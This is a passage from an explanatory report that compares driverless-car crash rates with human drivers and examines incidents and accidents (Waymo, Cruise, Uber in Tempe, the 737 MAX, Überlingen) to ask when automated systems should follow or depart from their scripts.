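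The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, paid for a separate comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal. Driverless-car companies had to report even trivial contacts, whereas human drivers often don't tell the police about theirs. The researchers therefore read the companies' reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for about 22% of 736 crashes.

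Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate ÷ human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
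| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Side impact or angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.23 | 0.12–0.45 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference, so we can't tell from these data whether Waymo's cars hit fewer pedestrians or cyclists. Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. It reports 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with the roughly 93 it estimates human drivers would have had, and 9 with cyclists, compared with roughly 65. Overall, it reports 82% fewer injury crashes.

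The size of the advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.7. Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and it adds an allowance for injury crashes not reported to the police. Waymo's injury rate in the city was 76% lower than the human rate in the first comparison and 90% lower in the second. The two comparisons also cover different years and count injuries differently.

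Part of the advantage comes from empty cars rather than from how the cars drive. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed, so there were fewer people to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint that covers every American operator, estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap in how often driverless and human crashes injure somebody. Newer vehicles don't seem to explain much of the advantage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for recent human-driven cars with modern driver assistance.

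The results also do not extend to other fleets. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's cars were, or may have been, the main contributor to 10 of the company's 64 driverless crashes. For Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless service in October 2023, the figure was 9 of 41. They couldn't calculate Cruise's crash rate because they had no mileage data for the company.

### What the average can't show

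We can't tell from a low crash rate whether driverless cars did well because they followed their script or because they departed from it at the right moments. A driverless car doesn't drink, text or fall asleep, and its sensors cover all directions at once. Those advantages would reduce crashes whether its rules were strict or loose. The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, as Teoh and colleagues point out, so a car could easily beat it even with a bad policy for breaking rules.

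Waymo's figures imply about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 for human drivers over the same distance. If 20 of the 182 happened because a car wrongly departed from its script, avoiding them would have increased the reduction from 82% to 84%. Few readers would notice that difference in a headline figure, but 20 injury crashes would be a good reason to change the software.

A company could separate the two explanations by running similar cars on the same streets with and without permission to break particular rules. It could also publish a log of every rule its cars relaxed, like the one Hajieghrary and colleagues' controller keeps in simulation. Waymo's downloadable data cover miles, locations and crashes, but not deliberate rule-breaking.

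Crash rates also leave out harm and danger that involve no collision. A patient may die because a stationary car delayed an ambulance. A car that passes a school bus while children are getting off isn't counted unless it hits one of them. Individual incidents are therefore worth examining, even though the accounts come from news reports and complaints, and nobody knows how many similar situations the cars handled well.

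### Stalled at dead traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that driverless cars stopped at the dead lights and in the middle of intersections.

Waymo said that its cars are programmed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, as California drivers must, and that they passed through more than 7,000 dead lights on the day of the power cut. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

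The 7,000 successes don't show how many cars stalled or for how long. The explanation does show a limit of the off-switch game, which assumes that answers take no time or effort, when here they took both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten staff each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 20 a minute. If the cars send 25 a minute, the backlog grows by five every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 15 minutes. On an ordinary day with 15 requests a minute, the same staff would keep up.

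The power cut also shows that cars that seem to operate independently can fail together without any faulty code. Each car's request for help may have been sensible, but trouble arose because hundreds of cars met the same problem on the same evening and relied on the same small group of people.

### In the way of fire crews and police

Emergency crews have a similar complaint about cars that stop and don't move. A TechCrunch investigation, cited in TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, found at least six incidents up to March 2026 in which police or other emergency workers had to take control of Waymo cars. One officer was on the way to a mass shooting. In June, another officer moved a Waymo that was blocking the road to a gas explosion at an apartment building. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026)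 reports that emergency officials in San Francisco and Austin told regulators the performance of driverless fleets, particularly Waymo's, seemed to be "backsliding".

Stopping in the lane is a prescribed fallback for driverless cars and counts as a minimal risk condition. But it is hazardous when another vehicle needs the lane, such as a fire engine behind the car.

In a letter of 8 July 2026 to driverless-car developers, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency workers. Some cars had blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had driven into emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke, flashing lights and traffic cones. The agency did not say how many incidents had occurred or name any company. It wrote, "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" It called the problem a "functional insufficiency", which in engineering usually means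 that a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation.

Kaplow argues that rules suit recurring situations. If NHTSA is right that such scenes are common, this suggests that developers should write detailed rules for them. Following rules such as "keep out of a road closed by cones" and "clear the lane when a siren approaches" doesn't take much moral judgement. But the car must recognise a cone in smoke, or work out which way a fire engine's driver wants to go, and ranking the rules won't help it do that. In some scenes the car will also have to depart from a rule, such as when it can only make room for an ambulance by crossing a solid line.

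Developers had until the end of July to present solutions. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reports that Waymo declined to comment on the letter and that NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation. Waymo has previously said that it works with emergency services and has remote-assistance and emergency-response teams. Axios expects companies either to improve the software or to hire more staff for such teams. California now requires companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds. More staff would help with a single blocked street, but a city-wide emergency could overwhelm them, as the power cut did.

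### Passing stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and wait until the lights turn off. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the Austin school district recorded 19 violations by Waymo's cars and Atlanta's public schools recorded 6. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

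Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 to correct a defect that could make them pass a bus after slowing or stopping. The recall was a software update, which had reached the whole fleet by 17 November, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's filing reported no collisions. But NHTSA found that most of the incidents reported to it came after that date. In November 2026 it opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix had worked.

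Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and a violation can lead to a citation only if someone records it. It would be more informative to know how many school buses with flashing lights the cars met before and after each update, and how often they waited.

These cases probably weren't sensible exceptions that went wrong, although they look like departures from the script. After stopping for the bus, a car has to keep track of why it stopped and wait until that reason has gone. Perhaps the software came to treat the bus as an ordinary stationary vehicle, which a car may often pass once the road looks clear. The car would then have driven round the bus as it would a broken-down truck, in one of the places where that manoeuvre is most dangerous.

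A crash on 8 May 2026 involved a similar lapse. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a police officer directing traffic by hand stopped a Waymo at an intersection. Other vehicles then blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo began updating the software in mid-September and finished in early November. The bus and hand-signal faults may have different causes, but in both the car obeyed a person's signal to stop and then moved again too early.

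### Closed lanes and a police traffic break

On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that debris could be cleared. A Waymo robotaxi tried to pass the patrol cars. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes it edging towards an opening and hesitating until officers closed the gap. It then stayed behind them.

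The car may have detected only slow vehicles with clear road ahead of them. In that case, overtaking was normal driving rather than a deliberate override of a police order. The software should have treated the patrol cars as a moving barrier, and the highway patrol regards traffic breaks as routine. Waymo had not explained the incident when Police1 published its report, and the highway patrol said it had not been in contact with Waymo about it.

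The day before, three Waymos had driven into a construction zone on another freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo suspended passenger trips on freeways in every city where it offered them.

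Waymo also recalled the fleet over closed freeway lanes. AutoSpies reports that the recall covered 4,488 cars and that there were eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, with three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo attributed the problem to unusual circumstances and was still working on a remedy. Eleven incidents in six weeks is a lot for a problem attributed to unusual circumstances, although it may be few compared with the number of closed lanes the cars passed correctly.

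According to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, Waymo had already tried to fix this problem with a recall earlier in 2026, because its cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed, and it resumed freeway service that summer. Including the school bus rule, cars went on breaking two safety rules after Waymo had updated the software. The difficulty was probably in recognising when the rules applied, and that part of the software is much harder to inspect than the written rules.

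Waymo's parking tickets in San Francisco have grown faster than its mileage. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports 589 tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 more by 19 July 2026. Dividing these by Waymo's local mileage gives about 44 tickets per million miles in 2024 and roughly 120 since then. The later mileage covers the whole Bay Area, so the later rate within the city was probably higher. Stricter enforcement or more passenger pick-ups per mile could explain some of the rise.

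The most common offence was stopping in spaces reserved for particular vehicles, such as tour buses. A human taxi driver might do the same to let a passenger out quickly. If Waymo's software had stored the restrictions and the cars stopped there anyway, they departed from their script thousands of times for convenience, not to prevent harm. If the software lacked that information, the stops were faults. The tickets don't show which is the case, but a record of what the software had stored about each space could.

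### Driving more assertively

Early driverless cars had a reputation for timidity, and in 2025 Waymo made its cars more assertive. Chris Ludwick, a product director at the company, said this was necessary to run a larger service on San Francisco's busy streets. An assertive car might start moving sooner at a four-way stop or change lanes into a smaller gap, neither of which necessarily breaks a rule. A timid car can be dangerous if drivers behind it lose patience and overtake.

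Waymo's crash figures provide a rough check on the change. About four-fifths of its 271.3 million miles came after the 56.7 million in Kusano and colleagues' study. If more assertive driving had made the cars much more dangerous, the reductions relative to human drivers should have shrunk. They barely moved:

| Crash type | Reduction over 56.7 million miles | Reduction over 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
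| Intersection | 96% | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 92% | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 82% | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 82% | 82% |

This doesn't prove that assertiveness was harmless. Waymo also expanded into new areas and made other changes to its software, and better perception could have hidden harm from bolder driving. The figures also exclude freeways, where the closed-lane incidents happened.

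Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations with the system in use. Some cars had driven through red lights, and others had entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Several of the red-light violations happened at one intersection in Maryland, where NHTSA said Tesla had already acted to correct the problem.

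These numbers can't be compared directly with Waymo's, because they come largely from complaints and from a far larger number of privately owned cars. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* mentions more recent testing in which Tesla's software sped and passed cyclists illegally, but gives no rates. In principle the supervisor should have prevented all 58 violations, so in each case the supervisor either didn't notice in time or let the car continue.

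Unpredictable behaviour makes that supervision harder. If a Tesla approaching a red light at 50 km/h normally brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it has to start braking about 32 metres before the line. A driver who expects it to brake has no reason to worry before that point. If she needs 1.5 seconds to realise that something is wrong and press the pedal, the car travels another 21 metres. Stopping in the remaining 11 metres takes about the hardest braking a car can manage on a dry road. A driver who trusted the car less would brake earlier, but she would also often brake when the car was about to stop by itself.

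### Do law-abiding cars surprise other drivers?

A car that keeps exactly to the speed limit or makes a full stop at an empty junction may surprise the driver behind. If this caused many crashes, driverless cars should be hit from behind more often than human-driven ones. Early records seemed to fit this prediction. Jang cites Favarò and colleagues' 2017 analysis of California test reports, which found that in most crashes another vehicle had hit the automated car from behind, usually when the automated car was stationary or barely moving.

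Rear-end collisions can make up most of a driverless car's crashes simply because the car avoids the other types. In Waymo's latest figures, they account for 53% of the listed injury crashes, compared with 17% for the human benchmark. But Waymo's cars had only 88 of them where human drivers would have had 169. This 48% reduction is the smallest for any type of injury crash. Waymo's cars hardly ever run into the vehicle in front, so in most of the remaining rear-end collisions, another vehicle runs into them.

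The comparison by Teoh and colleagues is more direct because it separates cars that were hit from behind from cars that hit the one in front. Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars. The confidence interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often, so the data don't establish a real reduction, but they are evidence against Waymo's style of driving causing many extra rear-end crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, so a comparison restricted to slow streets might be less favourable to Waymo.

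Jang looks at the same question across all operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, a driverless car hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it, whereas for human drivers the two numbers are equal. Driverless cars may be good at not hitting things, or they may brake abruptly and so get hit more. Jang thinks the data don't point to abrupt braking, because the driverless cars in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact 52% of the time, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. This is weak evidence against abrupt braking, since a car that brakes unexpectedly would often still be moving when the driver behind hit it.

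The clearest sign of a different driving style comes from other types of crash. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the driverless car was stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven cars in the same position. When one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42% and 5%. Some of these cars had presumably detected the danger and stopped, as a careful driver would. Others may have stopped where nobody expected a stationary car. We can't distinguish these cases from the data, and video of the ten seconds before each crash would be more useful than refining the statistics further.

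Caution also seems to prevent some crashes. Collisions in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 23% and 46% as large. Waiting for a larger gap would produce this result. But Jang classified the crashes with a language model whose labels matched the available official codes only 74% of the time, and Jang couldn't use those codes to check this category.

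None of these comparisons isolates the effect of obeying the law. To do that, researchers would need to test whether driverless cars are hit more often on streets where most drivers exceed the speed limit than on streets where most keep to it. The effect should be strongest on freeways, which Waymo and Teoh et al. both left out.

The crash counts also exclude much of the harm that surprising behaviour could cause. Waymo counts a crash in its comparison only if something touched its car, because police databases leave out vehicles that made no contact. This rule treats human-driven and driverless cars alike, but it means that if a driverless car stops without warning and the driver behind swerves into a cyclist, the collision doesn't count against the driverless car.

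## Accidents in which following or leaving the script decided the outcome

Crash rates seldom show why a machine acted as it did, but after some accidents investigators have obtained the machine's records. These can show what it detected, which rule it applied and roughly what a different choice would have changed. In four of the five cases below, a machine followed a script that was poorly suited to the situation. In the fifth, over Überlingen, a machine gave sound advice and one of the two crews did the opposite.

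### Tempe: a one-second pause before braking

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a lit road at night, well away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

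The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, switched between the two several times, and later labelled her a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It treated her as standing still or moving along the next lane. The software also couldn't assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for people doing that.

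The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and its script then prevented it from braking. The final report describes a narrower rule than the preliminary report, which had suggested that Uber disabled emergency braking altogether. If avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, the software did nothing for one second. This gave it time to check that the hazard was real and gave the safety driver time to take over, though no alarm alerted her. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gently. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

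If Uber had removed only the pause, the car would still have reached Herzberg at more than 30 mph. It was roughly 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the danger, and Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking. If Uber had also used the looser limit it adopted after the crash, the car would have reached her at a little over 20 mph. These rough calculations ignore any delay in the brakes themselves.

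The car also had Volvo's own braking system, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes were not able to prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on and with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed perfect sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the situation on a closed course with a dummy, and the Volvo either avoided it or slowed a great deal.

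The safety driver could also have prevented the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. It found that the driver's distraction was the probable cause and that Uber's poor safety culture led to several contributing failures.

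Uber later removed the pause, let the car brake hard even when it could only soften a collision, and kept Volvo's system switched on. The new software also kept an object's previous positions when its label changed. In Uber's simulation, it started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Most of that improvement came from recognising Herzberg earlier, because the old software did not register a need to brake for her until the last 1.2 seconds.

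### San Francisco: pulling over with someone underneath

On 2 October 2023, a woman entered a crosswalk in San Francisco against the signal, and oncoming traffic stopped her partway across. A Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from two reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent.

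The robotaxi hit the woman at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped after 1.8 seconds. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She was severely injured but survived.

The software had classified the crash as a side impact and did not detect that someone was under the car, so the car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition. After a light scrape, this would have cleared the lane for other traffic. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists the errors that Exponent identified: the car failed to detect the woman's location, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about its own position. Without these errors, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

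The car stopped when it did because a wheel was slipping against her legs, and the software detected that the car wasn't moving normally. According to Quinn Emanuel, it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Staying still would have spared her the dragging, though not the first two impacts. Koopman argues that the car should at least have waited for permission from Cruise's remote staff. They connected to the car's cameras and microphones within about five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but by then it was already moving. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

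The robotaxi might also have avoided hitting her. Nearly five seconds before it hit her, its predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision, but its software didn't consider collisions between other road users. Its camera recorded the Nissan hitting her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, but the robotaxi kept its speed. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided contact if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It sent its first braking command about half a second after she entered the lane.

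Koopman also thinks the car may have broken California's traffic law earlier in the sequence. While the pedestrian was crossing its lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. The law requires drivers to slow down or take other action needed to protect a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Whether this was a departure from the script or a fault depends on whether the software took that rule into account.

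California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. In November Cruise recalled its software so that its cars would stay where they were after such crashes. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff.

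### The Boeing 737 MAX: one faulty sensor against two pilots

In the Tempe and San Francisco accidents, no driver was actively trying to override the software, but in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes the pilots tried to override the automation and failed.

Boeing had added a program called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when it seemed to be pointing too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS relied on only one. On 29 October 2018, that sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave a reading about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the captain brought it back up more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

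The pilots could override MCAS with two switches that cut the power to the motor that moved the tail. Boeing expected crews to use them as they would for any other runaway of that motor. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the Lion Air crew never used the switches. The Ethiopian crew did, but their aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail with the hand wheel. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

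MCAS resembles the machines that proponents of intelligent disobedience want to build, because it overrode a person's control inputs to prevent an accident. But its false alarms had a common cause, a bad sensor reading that made it repeat the same error until the pilots could no longer recover. Comparing the aircraft's two sensors would have exposed the disagreement. The revised version compares them, acts only once for each high reading, and can't push the nose down with more force than the pilots can counter. American regulators kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months while Boeing made these and other changes.

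### Überlingen: two sources of instructions

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft are on course to collide, their systems coordinate, so that one crew hears the instruction "climb" and the other hears "descend". On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Germany's air accident bureau, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

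| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of nearby traffic | TCAS warns of nearby traffic |
| 43 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | Crew starts to descend; TCAS issues "climb" | TCAS issues "descend", and the crew soon complies |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS issues "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports the descent to the controller |
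| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" | |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The pilot in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. Neither crew had told the controller about the TCAS advisories when he repeated his instruction. He also said the other aircraft was on the Tupolev's right, when it was on the left. The two planes collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

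Both aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet. If the Tupolev's crew had climbed as TCAS instructed, it would have passed well above the Boeing. If both crews had ignored TCAS, the Boeing would have stayed at its assigned height, and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it:

| Tupolev follows | Boeing follows | Approximate vertical gap |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS: climbs | TCAS: descends | More than 1,100 feet |
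| Controller: descends | Controller: stays level | 1,100 feet |
| Controller: descends | TCAS: descends | None |

This assumes that each aircraft would otherwise have flown as it did. The controller acted late, but his instruction would probably still have prevented the collision if the Boeing hadn't descended too. The two crews needed to follow the same source, as we would expect from the argument from coordination.

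Pilots normally have to obey controllers, and the BFU found the international and national rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory, so it would be unfair to say that the Tupolev's crew simply broke a rule. According to the passages quoted by FlightGlobal, the system's design allows only one procedure, which is to follow the advisory even if that means disobeying a controller. American rules already included this procedure, according to *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012). A crew that follows TCAS may therefore depart from one part of its script, the controller's instruction, because another part ranks higher. This is safe only if every crew uses the same ranking, and the BFU reported a general conviction that TCAS makes sense only if crews worldwide comply with it.

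Skyguide, the controller's employer, drew the most criticism, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. For years it had tolerated one controller working alone on quiet nights while a colleague rested. International rules now require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even when a controller contradicts it. Engineers also revised the TCAS software to make it more likely to reverse its advice when one crew is doing the opposite.

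### Huntington Park: a police robot that couldn't call the police

The fifth case comes from NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019); no official investigation covers it. A security robot marked "POLICE" had been patrolling a park in Huntington Park, California, since June when a fight broke out there. Cogo Guebara ran to the robot and pressed its emergency button. She said it told her to "step out of the way". She kept pressing, and crouched in front of the camera in case it needed to see her face. A man with her then dialled 911. About 15 minutes later, after the fight had ended, an ambulance crew took away a woman with a bleeding head wound. The robot had continued along its route, playing a tune and stopping now and then to ask visitors to keep the park clean.

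The button wasn't yet connected to the police. Its calls went to Knightscope, the company that leased the robot to the city, and NBC News doesn't report whether anyone there answered. A robot allowed to leave its route could have stopped beside Guebara, but it couldn't have summoned an officer. Connecting the button or putting up a sign telling people to call 911 would have helped much more. The police chief said calls would go to the city's dispatch centre once the department finished connecting the robot.

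Anyone who had watched the robot for an afternoon could have predicted its movements. But Guebara misjudged what would happen if she pressed the button, and the lettering on the robot encouraged that mistake. The city had put up no signs explaining what the robot did. A Knightscope executive confirmed that the public's uncertainty about the robot's abilities helped it deter crime. But it can also mislead people who need help, and another visitor asked NBC News whether to still call 911.

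Other robots of the same model have failed in more ordinary ways. One fell into a fountain at an office complex in Washington, and another struck a toddler at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley.

### Would freedom to depart have helped?

| Accident | What the script required | What went wrong | What would probably have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Wait a second before emergency braking, and don't brake hard just to soften a crash | Software didn't recognise that Herzberg was crossing | Better tracking, Volvo's brakes or an attentive driver |
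| San Francisco | Pull over after a side impact | Software misread the crash and missed the person underneath | Staying still until someone had checked |
| 737 MAX | Push the nose down when it is too high | One sensor gave a false reading | Comparing two sensors |
| Überlingen | Follow TCAS, though the written rules were unclear | Only one crew followed it | One clear ranking for every crew |
| Huntington Park | Keep patrolling and send button calls to the company | The button didn't reach the police | A connected button or a clear sign |

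In San Francisco and on the two 737 MAX flights, the machine was acting on false information about its situation. Judgement based on false information will usually reach the wrong answer. Even with complete freedom to choose whether to pull over, the Cruise car would have decided on the basis that nobody was under it, so pulling over would still have seemed the considerate choice.

Better use of uncertainty might have helped in the Cruise and Uber accidents, where freedom to depart from the script wouldn't have been enough. The Cruise software had lost track of a pedestrian in the seconds before the impact, and the Uber software kept reclassifying Herzberg. Both were signs that the software's perception was unreliable. As in the off-switch game, such doubt is a reason to wait for a person. Designers could write that into a script, for example by making a car stay still after a collision if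 it has just lost track of someone, though the car would then sometimes block a lane for no good reason. A car that slowed down for every object it couldn't identify would also travel slowly and might irritate the drivers behind it.

The last 1.2 seconds in Tempe are the exception. By then the software had correctly predicted a collision, but a pause required by its script stopped it from braking. If the software had been allowed to override the pause, the car would have hit Herzberg at a lower speed, perhaps low enough for her to survive. But it would also have been allowed to brake for every false alarm, which the pause was meant to prevent.

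At Überlingen, the crew that departed from TCAS had what seemed to them a good reason. They were used to obeying air traffic controllers, and the one who gave them an urgent order appeared to have a better view of the traffic. A machine in their place might have reasoned the same way. It could have correctly judged that the order was probably accurate and still have caused the collision, because the result depended on what the other aircraft was doing at the same time.

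### Hindsight and missing cases

Uber's engineers chose the one-second pause before Herzberg's death because they were worried about cars braking hard for no reason. Before the fatal crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and other incidents involving cars in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these rear-end collisions followed needless braking, but they show why Uber might have worried about it. The NTSB accepts that briefly holding back an action may be technically reasonable in a system still under development, but it criticizes Uber for removing other protections at the same time and for preventing the car from braking hard to soften a crash.

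Cruise's staff made a similar defence. Koopman reports that some called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track the pedestrian through this particular crash, and used the phrase "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence was unusual, but a designer could prepare for the much broader category of people falling or running into the next lane without foreseeing a hit-and-run. A fair test of a design is whether it copes with that whole category, using only what its designers could have known beforehand.

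Selection bias is harder to correct for. Accident reports exist because something went badly wrong, so they leave out the occasions when the same rule worked. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If the pause had prevented one needless emergency stop in every 100 trips, it would have prevented about 500, and none would appear in an accident report. Departures from the script that prevented harm are missing too, because if a car crosses a solid line and avoids a child, there is no crash to investigate. Nobody can therefore tell from these five cases whether following scripts or leaving them causes more accidents.

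The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. They used the two switches to cut power to the tail motor and landed safely. Afterwards they reported some of the faults but not their use of the switches, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew had the most important information.

Aviation authorities do investigate many near misses, which fills part of the gap. *Schlussbericht BER1315/HLX3680*, by the Swiss accident bureau (Büro für Flugunfalluntersuchungen), describes a case in which one crew reported a TCAS climb and the other a TCAS descent, as the system intends. Near misses can also give warning of a crash. Albright describes how two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people nearly collided in January 2001, after a trainee controller gave one of them an instruction that conflicted with TCAS. The pilots saw each other in time. The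 rules for such a conflict were still unclear when the Überlingen accident happened 17 months later.

Investigators of driverless cars depend heavily on the companies for such evidence. The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash but didn't mention it when they briefed regulators. They planned to play a video and let it "speak for itself", but in three of the meetings poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing it properly. The law firm interviewed 88 current or former staff and contractors but none of the regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the report doesn't cover General Motors' internal discussions.

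## What laws and safety standards require

Legislators and regulators can decide before an accident happens whether a driverless car may break a traffic rule to prevent harm. California lets the company build in an exception for safety, while Germany requires the car to stop and refer the decision to a person. Britain and the United Nations have drafted standards that require cars both to obey traffic law and to avoid harm.

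### California: an exception for safety

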